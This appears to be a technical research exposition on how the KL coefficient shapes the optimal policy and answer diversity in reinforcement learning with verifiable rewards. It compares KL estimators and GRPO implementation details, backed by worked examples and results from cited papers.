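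A more direct test is to look at the ratios between correct answers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of problems with several valid solutions and a verifier that identifies which solution a response contains. They measure diversity as the probability that two correct responses contain different solutions. Conditioning the reference model on success leaves each solution's share of correct responses unchanged, so the conditioned reference would have the same diversity as the reference model. Any fall in diversity on a prompt is therefore a departure from the conditioned reference.

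For Qwen2.5-3B, diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of problem and three training methods, including MaxRL. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. The test problems were not in the training set, so the loss of diversity carried over to new prompts.

Both sets of findings can be true, because a model trained without a penalty can keep most of its other abilities and still lose most of its alternative solutions. When a model settles on one of its own likely answers, its divergence on that prompt can be much smaller than if it had learned an unfamiliar answer from another model. In the digit example, if the starting network gives all five right labels equal probability, always choosing one of them adds log 5, or 1.61 nats, to the divergence of the conditioned reference.

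## Does the KL term keep successes ranked above failures?

The KL term can outweigh the reward for a single response. The penalty β·log(π/π_ref) may exceed 1 for a correct response that training has made much more probable. It is negative for a wrong response that training has made less probable, which raises that response's score. Whether this ranks failures above successes depends on whether we compare the changes in two responses' probabilities, the probabilities themselves, the scores, or whole policies.

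### Individual responses

Take a right response y and a wrong response w. At the exact optimum,

π*(y)/π*(w) = e^{1/β}·π_ref(y)/π_ref(w).

The factor e^{1/β} is greater than 1 for every positive β, so every success is more likely relative to every failure under the optimal policy than under the reference model.

At the optimum, a wrong response w is still more likely than a correct response y if the reference model gives w more than e^{1/β} times the probability of y. In the five-response example, the reference model gives the correct response y₁ a probability of 0.10 and the wrong response y₄ a probability of 0.25, a ratio of 2.5. At β = 2, e^{1/β} is about 1.65, so y₄ stays more likely at the optimum, with a probability of 0.189 compared with 0.125 for y₁. Response y₁ becomes more likely than y₄ when β is below 1/ln 2.5, or about 1.09.

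With real text the ratios are much larger. Suppose the reference model's log-probability averages −0.3 per token, and compare a wrong answer of 200 tokens with a right one of 1,000. The wrong answer's log-probability is 240 nats higher, so the right answer becomes more likely under the optimal policy only if β is below 0.0042. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy may still succeed almost every time, because many long right answers share the probability of success. No single failure can have a probability above 1 − q_β, the total for all failures. The ranking of individual responses therefore matters little when we sample from the policy, but it can matter when we search for the single most likely response.

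The same dependence on the reference model arises in training from human preferences. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response in a pair than to the rejected one. Even an ideally trained model would rank some pairs wrongly because of the reference model it started from, and actual trained models did far worse.

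### The penalised score

The objective J is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the *penalised score*

S(y) = r(y) − β·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ).

At the optimum, this score is the same for every response, so it doesn't rank successes above failures. If one response scored higher than another, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher would raise J. A success has a log-ratio of 1/β − log Z and a failure has one of −log Z, so both score β·log Z. At β = 0.25 in the five-response example, the penalty subtracts 0.169 from each success and adds 0.831 to each failure, so all five responses score 0.831.

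Researchers have found this condition several times. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) uses it to check computed policies by plotting the score of every action in a state. If the scores are all equal, the policy is optimal. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) states the condition for language models, requiring that one constant exist for each prompt.

Away from the optimum, a success scores below a failure when the success's log-ratio exceeds the failure's by more than 1/β. The policy has then raised the success's probability, relative to the failure's, by more than the optimal factor. For example, a policy might give the five responses probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.01, again with β = 0.25.

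| Response | Reward | Log-ratio | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | −0.693 | 1.173 |
| y₂ | 1 | −1.482 | 1.370 |
| y₃ | 1 | 1.587 | 0.603 |
| y₄, y₅ | 0 | −3.219 | 0.805 |

The average score under this policy is 0.674. An update that uses this average as its baseline lowers the probability of the right response y₃ and raises that of both wrong ones. The neglected successes y₁ and y₂ score furthest above the baseline. The update is correct for the penalised objective, but it would seem odd to anyone who expects training to reinforce every right answer.

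### Training on a constant score

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) turns this condition into a training method called AGRO (Any-Generation Reward Optimization). Its loss is half the variance of S(y) across responses to the same prompt. The variance is zero at π* and at no other policy that can produce the same responses as the reference model.

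For two responses, the update is proportional to

r₁ − r₂ − β·(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂),

where ℓ is the log-ratio of each response. If one is right and the other wrong, the update stops when the log-ratios differ by 1/β. If both are right, it stops when the log-ratios are equal, which restores the reference model's ratio between them.

Because the score is constant over all responses, the samples can come from any model that gives every response some probability. In a small problem with responses drawn from the reference model, AGRO converged to π*, while an ordinary KL-regularised policy gradient on the same data did not. When the responses come from the current policy, the gradient of the AGRO loss with the sampling distribution held fixed is proportional to the ordinary policy gradient. The full gradient has an extra term because changing the policy also changes which responses it samples.

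Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH with a 0/1 reward, β = 0.001 and four responses per prompt. Test performance rose by 7% over the starting model with the full gradient, and by 4% with either the ordinary policy gradient or AGRO without the extra term. The 7% is an average of only two runs, so it is weak evidence that the extra term helps. AGRO also did better than the ordinary gradient in a run that used only responses from the reference model, with β = 0.01, but the two did about equally well when the training data mixed new responses with replayed ones.

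To use the condition, a method must handle the unknown constant β·log Z. Tang and colleagues replace it with the average score of the other responses in the group, while Brantley and colleagues' A*-PO estimates it in advance from the reference model. Zhang notes that if the network cannot represent π*, fitting the condition by least squares may not produce the policy with the highest J. Maximising J minimises KL(π‖π*), whereas least squares minimises the average squared log-ratio between π and π* over the sampled responses.

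### Whole policies

For two policies π and π′ with success probabilities q and q′, the difference in the objective is

J(π′) − J(π) = (q′ − q) − β·( KL(π′‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref) ).

As β approaches 0, so does the second term, and the policy that succeeds more often ranks higher. If two policies succeed equally often, the one closer to the reference model ranks higher at every positive β. Dymetman illustrates this with four policies for the five-response example. The first is the conditioned reference, and the second always gives y₁. The third is the conditioned reference with 7% of its probability moved to wrong responses, split 0.4 to 0.6 between y₄ and y₅. The fourth is the policy in the previous table, which gives y₃ 88% of the time.

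| Policy | Success | KL from reference, nats | Distance from conditioned reference | J, β = 0.5 | J, β = 0.1 | J, β = 0.05 | J, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned reference | 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.653 | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| Always y₁ | 1 | 2.303 | 0.80 | −0.151 | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.977 |
| 7% moved to failures | 0.93 | 0.441 | 0.07 | 0.710 | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| Mostly y₃ | 0.98 | 1.223 | 0.54 | 0.368 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.968 |

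At β = 0.5, the policy that fails 7% of the time has the highest objective of the four. The conditioned reference overtakes it once β is below 0.278, and the policy that mostly gives y₃ does so below 0.064. Always giving y₁ becomes better than mostly giving y₃ only below 0.019. By β = 0.01, the policies rank by success rate, and the two that always succeed rank by their divergence, lowest first. Closeness to the conditioned reference does not determine this order, because the policy with 7% failures ranks last even though it is the closest of the other three in total variation.

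Each of these crossing points is the difference in success divided by the difference in divergence, so how small β must be depends on which two policies are compared. The optimal policy can therefore sometimes fail even though, as Dymetman showed, the conditioned reference beats any other given policy when β is small enough. At every positive β, the tilted reference beats the conditioned reference by −β·log q_β. In this example, that margin is only 0.0000045 at β = 0.1.

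### Bonuses with a fixed limit

Training designers often want a secondary preference, for example for shorter or more varied solutions, that never outweighs correctness. A simple way to get one is to use the reward

r(y) + ε·s(y),

where s(y) is between 0 and 1 and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Every success then scores at least 1 and every failure at most ε, whatever the policy. Without a KL term, the best policy always succeeds and uses the successes with the highest s.

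Several recent methods follow this approach, mostly by giving the bonus only to successes. *ExTra* (2026) adds a novelty bonus to the GRPO score of correct responses, so these always score above the incorrect ones in the same group. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) also gives a non-negative bonus to correct responses only, but it guarantees this ranking only before applying a separate penalty that can reduce the reward of any response.

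*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) trains without known answers, so it scores responses +1 if they agree with the majority answer and −1 otherwise, then adjusts the scores of the agreeing ones by at most 0.05. This adjustment is too small to move an agreeing response below a disagreeing one. However, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify the adjustment. If all eight responses agree and one receives an extra 0.05, its normalized score is +2.65 and the others' are −0.38. An extra 0.005 would give the same normalized scores.

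The KL term has no such limit. As the probability of a wrong response falls toward zero, its log-ratio goes to minus infinity and its penalised score goes to plus infinity. At β = 0.25, the wrong response y₄ scores 5.4 once its probability has fallen from 0.25 to 10⁻¹⁰.

This is why the optimum keeps some failures at every positive β. Start from the conditioned reference and move a small probability δ to the failures, in the reference model's proportions. The average reward falls by δ, while the KL divergence falls by about

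δ·( log(1/δ) + log((1−p)/p) + 1 ).

Since log(1/δ) grows without limit as δ shrinks, β log(1/δ) exceeds δ once δ is small enough. A policy that never fails can therefore always gain by failing very rarely. *Rate or Fate?* reaches the same conclusion by tracking the probability of a bad response during training, which has an equilibrium strictly between 0 and 1 for any positive β.

### Potential-based shaping

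Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that another way of adding rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The reward added at each step equals the change in some function of the state, called a *potential*. For text, the state is the prefix written so far. A designer might choose a potential Φ that estimates the chance of success from each prefix, so that a promising step earns a reward immediately.

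Without discounting, the extra rewards for a response add up to Φ at its end minus Φ at the prompt, because the values in between cancel. Suppose Φ is 0.2 at the prompt and 0 for every finished response. If the first step raises Φ to 0.7, it earns +0.5, and finishing earns −0.7. If the first step lowers Φ to 0.1, it earns −0.1, and finishing earns another −0.1. Both totals are −0.2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that this kind of shaping shifts every policy's average return by the same amount, so the order of the policies stays the same. The shaping also leaves the tilted reference unchanged, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies the numerator and Z by the same number.

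The condition on finished responses is necessary. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general formula for the total, which includes the potential of the last state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this potential must be zero in tasks that end, because otherwise it could change the optimal policy.

The KL term looks like potential-based shaping but fails this condition. Its contribution at each token is −β·log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), which is the change in

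Φ(s) = −β·log( π(s)/π_ref(s) ),

where π(s) is the probability of everything written after the prompt up to s. For a finished response, this Φ is the whole penalty, which differs between responses. It also changes whenever the policy changes, whereas a potential of the usual kind is fixed in advance. At the optimum, Φ for a finished response equals β·log Z − r(y). Adding it to the reward cancels r(y) completely, which is why every response has the same score.

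Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards may make the optimal policy worse unless we assume more about the problem. The bounded bonus does not contradict this, because it relies on the known gap of 1 between success and failure. It also preserves less, since it changes which successful policy is best.

### Using a bonus and a penalty together

With both terms in the objective, the optimum is proportional to

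π_ref(y)·exp( (r(y) + ε·s(y))/β ).

The factor on any success is at least e^{(1−ε)/β} times the factor on any failure. Among successes, the bonus can change the ratio between two responses' probabilities by as much as e^{ε/β}. So ε/β, in nats, determines how much the bonus can shift the reference model's relative probabilities. For ε = 0.05, the largest change is a factor of 3.5 at β = 0.04 and e⁵⁰ at β = 0.001.

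If ε stays fixed as β goes to zero, the bonus eventually overrides those preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference model can produce. With the bonus included, these are the successes with the largest s. If several are tied, their probabilities keep the same ratios as under the reference model.

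If instead ε = cβ for a constant c, the two terms shrink together. The factor on a success becomes e^{1/β}·e^{c·s(y)}, so its second part doesn't depend on β. As β goes to zero, the failures vanish and the policy approaches

π_c(y)·e^{c·s(y)} / Σ_{y′} π_c(y′)·e^{c·s(y′)},

which is the conditioned reference tilted by the bonus. In the five-response example, let s be 1 for y₁, 0.5 for y₂ and 0 for y₃. Their shares of the total probability of success are as follows.

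| Bonus weight and KL coefficient | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, any β | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.360 |
| ε = 0.1, β = 0.1 | 0.334 | 0.445 | 0.221 |
| ε = 0.1, β = 0.02 | 0.838 | 0.151 | 0.010 |
| ε = 0.1, β = 0.01 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.0001 |
| ε = β, any β | 0.334 | 0.445 | 0.221 |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 without changing the bonus thus turns a mild preference for y₁ into a near-certainty. Lowering ε by the same factor keeps the preference as it was. *DRPO* (2025), a method for making reasoning more efficient, aims for a distribution of the same form. It multiplies a base distribution by the exponential of a length reward divided by its own KL coefficient, λ, so 1/λ corresponds to c.

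### Penalising divergence only among successes

Another option is to change the penalty so that it protects the variety of right answers without protecting wrong ones. The derivation here is not from the papers named above. Of the parts into which the chain rule splits the KL divergence, keep only KL_right, the divergence among right responses, and maximise

q·(1 − β·KL_right).

The objective equals 1 if the policy always succeeds and KL_right is zero, and is below 1 otherwise. The conditioned reference is therefore the unique optimum for every positive β, not only in the limit. A standard network can only approach this optimum, but the objective stays finite as it does, unlike KL(π‖π_c).

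With the KL term, only the best policy is sure to keep its rank. At β = 0.1, the policy that fails 7% of the time scores 0.93, while the one that always gives y₁, and so never fails, scores 0.84.

The difficulty is in estimating KL_right, which depends on the probabilities of responses given success, π(y)/q and π_ref(y)/p. In the gradient, each success has the weight

1 − β·( log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(q/p) )

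and each failure has weight zero. Training observes the first logarithm but not q or p. An error in p is usually harmless, because p is fixed for each prompt, so the error only rescales the reward for success. The value of q changes with every update, and small groups estimate it poorly. In a group of eight, a second success doubles the estimated q and so changes the estimate of KL_right by 0.69 nats. For comparison, the policy that always gives y₁ has a KL_right of 1.61.

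Leaving out log(q/p) avoids the estimate. The objective is then the average of r(y)·(1 − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))), which is the usual penalised score with the failures set to zero. For a given q, the best policy still keeps the reference model's ratios among successes, so what remains is to maximise

q·(1 − β·log(q/p)).

The derivative with respect to q is 1 − β − β·log(q/p). If β is below 1/(1 + log(1/p)), the derivative is positive all the way up to q = 1, so the optimum is again the conditioned reference. This limit on β is 0.178 for p = 0.01 and 0.067 for p = 10⁻⁶. Above it, the optimal success probability is p·e^{1/β − 1}, which is less than 1.

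Both versions still need enough successes to compare with one another. On a prompt where the policy succeeds 1% of the time, only 13% of batches of 64 responses contain two or more successes, so the penalty would rarely have any information about how the policy divides its probability among right answers.

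## Does the coefficient in training code mean what the formula says?

The formula for q_β assumes that training maximises q − β·KL(π‖π_ref), with rewards of exactly 0 and 1 and a fixed reference model. Widely used training code rescales the reward, replaces the penalty with an estimate that has a different gradient, or updates the reference model during training. Any of these alters the relation between β and the final success probability, sometimes by many orders of magnitude.

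### Standardised rewards

GRPO divides the reward by the standard deviation of the group but leaves the penalty as it is. In a very large group, this widens the gap between a success and a failure from 1 to 1/√(q(1−q)). The log-odds rise by this gap divided by β, which is the same as training on the plain 0/1 reward with the coefficient

β_eff = β·√(q(1−q)).

The standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is at most 0.5, so standardisation at least halves the coefficient. The reduction is larger when the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

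Because q changes during training, so does β_eff. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, models this as a series of rounds. Each round standardises with the previous policy's success probability and then finds the exact optimum. A small constant ε (unrelated to the bonus weight of the previous section) prevents division by zero. The recursion is

log( q_n/(1−q_n) ) = log( p/(1−p) ) + 1/( β·√(q_{n−1}(1−q_{n−1}) + ε) ).

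Suppose p = 0.1, β = 1 and ε is close to zero. With standardisation, the success probability starts at the reference model's value, goes to 0.757, then 0.534, then 0.452, and settles at 0.453. Without standardisation, the optimum is 0.232.

Mroueh proves that the recursion has at least one fixed point for any positive ε, and that every fixed point is above p. The second result follows because each round adds a positive amount to the reference model's log-odds. A fixed point q* attracts nearby starting values if

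β > q*(1−q*)·|2q*−1| / ( 2·(q*(1−q*)+ε)^{3/2} ).

At q* = 0.453 the right side is about 0.09, so β = 1 easily meets the condition.

The recursion can have several fixed points. In the same example, a policy that started above 0.967 would move toward 1, because the standard deviation shrinks as failures become rare, which widens the gap between the scores. With β = 0.5, the recursion gets very close to 1 even when it starts from the reference model, while the optimum without standardisation is 0.45. The recursion can also fail to settle. With p = 0.001, β = 5 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the success probability jumps to 0.35, falls to 0.0015 and then rises to 0.14. Real training is less prone to such swings because it takes small steps and recomputes the standard deviation often.

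Mroueh compared the theory with a GRPO run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a half-billion-parameter Qwen model and β = 0.1. The mean success rate on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. At this coefficient the log-odds should rise by at least 20, so the fixed point is practically 1 for any question that the reference model solved at least once in the 50 attempts used to measure p. The measured success rates moved toward the fixed points but did not reach them, which he attributes to statistical and computational error. The run made one pass through the training set, so it is a better test of whether success rates move toward the fixed points than of whether they reach them.

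Real groups are small, which limits the effect. The following calculation is not from the paper. Only groups that contain both rewards, 0 and 1, contribute to the reward part of the update. Averaging over all possible groups of G responses gives a log-odds shift that approaches √(G−1)/β as q approaches 0 or 1. For G = 8, the shift is between 1.86/β at q = 0.5 and 2.65/β at the extremes. This has the same effect as dividing the coefficient by about 2 to 2.6, and the optimum for p = 0.1 and β = 1 becomes 0.42.

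The order of operations also matters. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how PPO-style training subtracts the penalty from the reward and then standardises the result. This scales both by the same factor, so β still sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward, as it does in the formula.

### Three estimates of the KL divergence

Training estimates the divergence from the sampled responses. Let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y). The three usual estimates are

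k1 = −log ρ,
k2 = ½·(log ρ)²,
k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

For responses drawn from π, both k1 and k3 average to KL(π‖π_ref). k3 includes an extra term, ρ − 1, which averages to zero but makes every estimate non-negative and usually less noisy. The average of k2 generally differs from the KL divergence.

An accurate average does not guarantee the right gradient. Changing the weights affects an estimate K and also which responses the policy produces, so the full gradient has two parts:

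∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K·∇log π].

Code that puts the estimate *in the reward* treats K as a fixed number and subtracts it from the score, which gives only the second part. Code that puts it *in the loss* differentiates K directly, which gives only the first part.

For k1, the first part is E[∇log π] = Σ_y ∇π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty on average, whatever the value of β. k1 gives the full gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) when it is in the reward instead.

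Differentiating k2 gives log(π/π_ref)·∇log π, the same term that k1 contributes to the loss gradient when it is in the reward. Liu and colleagues prove this equivalence for responses sampled from the current policy, treating each response as a single action. If k2 is instead applied to each token in the loss, a token's gradient includes the divergence at that token but not the token's effect on divergence at later tokens.

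GRPO puts k3 in the loss. Its derivative is (1−ρ)·∇log π. The 1 averages to zero, and the rest gives

−E_π[ρ·∇log π] = −Σ_y π_ref(y)·∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

This is the gradient of the reversed divergence. The estimate has the right average for KL(π‖π_ref), but the update reduces KL(π_ref‖π).

In the two-response example, the reference model gives the right response with probability 0.1 and the policy gives it with probability 0.5, so ρ is 0.2 for the right response and 1.8 for the wrong one. The middle columns below give the factor on ∇log π. The last column gives the difference between them, which is how strongly the penalty pulls the success probability down.

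| Estimate and place | Right response | Wrong response | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | 1.609 | −0.588 | 2.197 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.800 | −0.800 | 1.600 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.809 | 0.212 | 0.597 |

The correct pull is 2.197, the increase in the log-odds. In this example, k2 averages 0.734 while the true divergence is 0.511, but using k2 in the loss still gives the correct gradient.

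With k3 in the reward, the pull is the correct one minus the pull of the reversed divergence. Training then follows the gradient of

q − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π_ref‖π).

This objective has no maximum. Its last term grows without limit as the trained model's probability of any response that the reference model can give approaches zero, whether that response is right or wrong.

### The optimum under the reversed penalty

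Suppose that the whole response is one choice and that training maximises q − β·KL(π_ref‖π). The chain rule again favours keeping the reference model's ratios within each group of responses, and it leaves d(p‖q) as the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1−p)/(1−q) − p/q = 1/β,

which simplifies to q(1−q) = β(q−p). The solution is

q = ½·( 1 − β + √((1−β)² + 4βp) ).

For small β, the sacrifice is close to β(1−p), so it shrinks in proportion to β. Under the intended penalty, it shrinks exponentially in 1/β. The table compares the two.

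| β | Intended, p = 0.5 | Reversed, p = 0.5 | Intended, p = 10⁻⁶ | Reversed, p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.090 | 0.99985 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.048 | 0.978 | 0.100 |
| 0.04 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.020 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.040 |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 0.0005 | 5 × 10⁻⁴²⁹ | 0.0010 |

At β = 0.04 and p = 0.5, the reversed penalty keeps the success probability 2% below 1, a shortfall more than a billion times larger than under the intended penalty. This happens because KL(π_ref‖π) becomes infinite if the policy stops giving the reference model's wrong answers altogether.

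On very hard prompts, the reversed penalty can be milder than the intended one. With p = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1, the optimal policy succeeds 2% of the time under the intended penalty and 90% under the reversed one. At 90% success, the intended divergence is 12.1 nats and the reversed divergence is only 2.3, because the reversed direction averages over the reference model's responses and so gives little weight to successes, which that model almost never produces.

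These figures are exact only when a single choice decides the outcome, but real code applies k3 to every token. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the expected gradient is then the sum of the gradients of KL(π_ref‖π) for each next-token distribution, with prefixes sampled from the policy. This gradient leaves out how a change in the policy would change which prefixes are sampled.

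The result depends on how the risk of failure is spread over the response. Suppose that the policy must get many tokens right in turn, that the reference model has only a small chance of error at each, and that one error ruins the response. If u is the reference model's error probability at a token and V is the policy's chance of finishing correctly after a right token, the policy's error probability there is about βu/(V+β). Combining this over all the tokens gives

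1 − q = β·log(q/p).

This derivation is also not from the papers. At β = 0.04, the sacrifice is 2.7% instead of 2.0% when p = 0.5, and 52% instead of 4% when p = 10⁻⁶. For hard prompts, β and p alone do not determine the sacrifice under the k3 penalty. Mroueh assumes the exact KL divergence and notes that Vojnovic and Yun (2025) study the policy that results from the approximation used in practice.

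GRPO combines the reversed penalty with standardised rewards, which partly offset the penalty. In the one-choice case with β = 0.04 and p = 0.5, the sacrifice falls from 2% to about 0.8% with groups of 8, and to about 0.3% with groups of 64.

### What the estimates did in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Their baseline was the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, and they did not divide by a standard deviation. With k1 in the loss, training became unstable at some coefficients on Qwen and at all but 0.1 on Llama. This fits the prediction that k1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. With k3 in the reward, performance collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. They attribute the collapse to the gradient's bias and variance, but an objective with no maximum would also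 be expected to cause it.

Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but k1 gave better models. The table gives k1's average relative advantage over k3 at β = 0.05. The other subjects are college physics, chemistry and biology.

| Model | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

A further comparison on Qwen at β = 0.1 used k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone, and so did k1 in the reward alone. This is good evidence that the gradient matters more than the choice between k1 and k3.

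The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the direction of the penalty and how much from its strength. The same β gives different sacrifices under the two penalties, and the experiments matched the coefficients rather than the resulting divergence. Putting k3 in the loss penalises KL(π_ref‖π), and this divergence stayed lower with that choice, as expected. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not explain the difference in accuracy.

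Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 7,300 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem and a large KL coefficient of 0.5. Every update used fresh responses from the current policy. The curves for k1 in the loss were almost indistinguishable from those of a run without a penalty. This agrees with the zero expected gradient and suggests that the added noise does not always destabilise training.

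They also compared k2 and k3 in the loss. Both led to lower reward than the run without a penalty. With k2, the policy stayed closer to the reference model, and rewards and response lengths varied less than with k3. The factor that multiplies ∇log π in each gradient helps explain this. If training has made a response a thousand times more probable, k2 pushes its probability back down with a factor of log 1000, or about 6.9, while k3's factor is 0.999 and can never exceed 1. If training has made a response a thousand times less probable, the factor is about −6.9 for k2 and −999 for k3.

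The k3 penalty thus depends on large corrections from responses that the policy rarely samples. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of its factor is the *chi-squared divergence* between π_ref and π, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. With p = 0.5, the variance is about 12 when q = 0.98 and about 250,000 when the policy fails once in a million attempts. A group of eight responses from a policy with q = 0.98 contains no failures 85% of the time, and the update then includes none of the large corrections that keep q below 1.

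The setting is easy to miss. Shah and colleagues list the options that three training libraries use to put k1 in the reward. In one of them, veRL, the user has to set both where the estimate is applied and which type to use.

### Responses from an older policy

Training often makes several updates with the same batch, so the responses come from an older policy π_old. To correct for this, the reward term includes the importance weight w = π/π_old. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's penalty term lacks this weight, and they correct this by replacing k3 with w·k3.

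The weight does more than adjust for the older samples, because it too depends on the model's parameters. Differentiating the product gives

∇(w·k3) = w·(ρ − 1 − log ρ)·∇log π + w·(1 − ρ)·∇log π = −w·log ρ·∇log π.

The terms in ρ cancel, leaving the gradient of the intended penalty, KL(π‖π_ref). This holds even for the first update on a new batch, when w equals 1 but still has a non-zero derivative. One extra factor therefore corrects both the direction of the penalty and the mismatch between the policies, if the software differentiates through w.

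A token-by-token correction still uses prefixes from the older policy. Shah and colleagues explain that an exact correction for a whole response requires multiplying the weights of all its tokens, and that this product varies enormously. If each of 1,000 tokens became 1% more probable, the product would be about 21,000.

Zhang and colleagues built a family of methods on these derivations, called Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG). They trained Qwen3-4B on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested it on the 2025 AIME. After 400 steps, the RPG version with a KL(π‖π_old) penalty and separately clipped weights averaged 50.7%, compared with 33.5% for GRPO and 44.7% for DAPO. The methods also differed in how they clipped the weights, chose problems and set the reference model, so the result does not isolate the effect of the missing weight.

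### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO divides both the reward term and the penalty term for each response by the number of tokens in the response, T. If all responses are equally long, the division cancels and β keeps its value. If lengths differ, long responses count for less in both terms.

The effective coefficient differs from the β in the formula if the code divides only one of the two terms by the response length. For example, if a program sums the reward term over a response's T tokens but averages the penalty over them, the effective coefficient is β/T. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a setting of 0.04 acts like 0.00004.

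With k1 in the reward, dividing by length leaves the optimum unchanged if the code first subtracts the average penalised score for the prompt. At that optimum, the tilted reference, every response has the average score, so its contribution to the gradient is zero before the division. Length can still affect how quickly training approaches the optimum.

### When the reference model moves

Resetting the reference model to the current policy also changes what β means. If training reaches the exact optimum for the intended penalty, the log-odds rise by 1/β. After a reset, the next round starts from the new reference and adds another 1/β. After m rounds,

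log( q_m/(1−q_m) ) = log( p/(1−p) ) + m/β.

After m rounds, the policy's probability of each response y is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(m·r(y)/β), where π_ref is the original reference model. This is also the optimal policy for a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/m. If the original reference model's success probability is p = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1, one round raises that probability to 2.2% and a second raises it to 99.8%.

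If a run resets the reference model, its β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many resets there were and how far training got between them. A round that stops early adds only the shift in log-odds it has reached by then. Each further round raises the log-odds of success again, so there is no final optimum below perfect success.

Resets also weaken the reversed penalty. Each round that reaches the exact optimum multiplies the failure probability by roughly β. In the one-choice case with p = 0.5 and β = 0.04, three such rounds reduce it from 50% to 2.0%, then 0.075%, then 0.003%. Real rounds rarely reach the optimum, so these figures don't show how resets affect measured accuracy.

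Some methods move the reference model with every batch. RPG penalises divergence from the policy that generated the responses, and updates that policy after a fixed number of steps or when the divergence passes a limit. It can store the old policy's log-probabilities with the data, which avoids keeping a second model in memory. β then controls the speed of training rather than the final success probability. Starting from p = 10⁻⁴ with β = 1, the success probability reaches 69% after ten rounds of exact optimisation and 99.7% after fifteen. If the original reference model were held fixed, it would never exceed 0.03% with the same β.

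Zhang applies the same idea to training in which many machines generate responses using older and newer copies of the model. In the version that treats each response as a single action, the target for a batch is the policy that produced it, reweighted by exp(r/β). If every batch comes from a policy k updates old and each fit is exact, the log-odds of a reward of 1 rise by an average of 1/((k+1)β) per update. At β = 1, a delay of four updates cuts the average rise from 1 to 0.2.

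The reference in this method is the distribution that produced the text, including the effects of temperature and any numerical differences between the generation and training software. Two runs with the same model and β can therefore have different targets if they generate text differently.

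## Why do trained models lose diversity if the exact optimum keeps it?

On each prompt, the exact optimum's log-odds of success are 1/β above the reference model's. Its success probability q_β is therefore greater than the reference model's p, and its pass@k is at least as high for every k. Even with a heavy penalty of β = 1, when a success probability of 0.01 rises only to 0.027, pass@256 rises from 0.92 to 0.999. Average pass@k over many prompts also rises, because it doesn't fall on any prompt. At β = 0, every optimal policy always succeeds, so pass@k is 1.

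D'Aliberti and colleagues measured variety among right answers. Pass@k doesn't capture this variety, since a policy that always gives the same right answer also has a pass@k of 1. A fall in pass@k is a separate loss, in which the model becomes less likely to produce any right answer on some prompts. Trained models show both losses, even though the exact optimum avoids them.

### Trained models that fall below their starting point

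*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR by sampling many responses to each problem. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on programming and on mathematics with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

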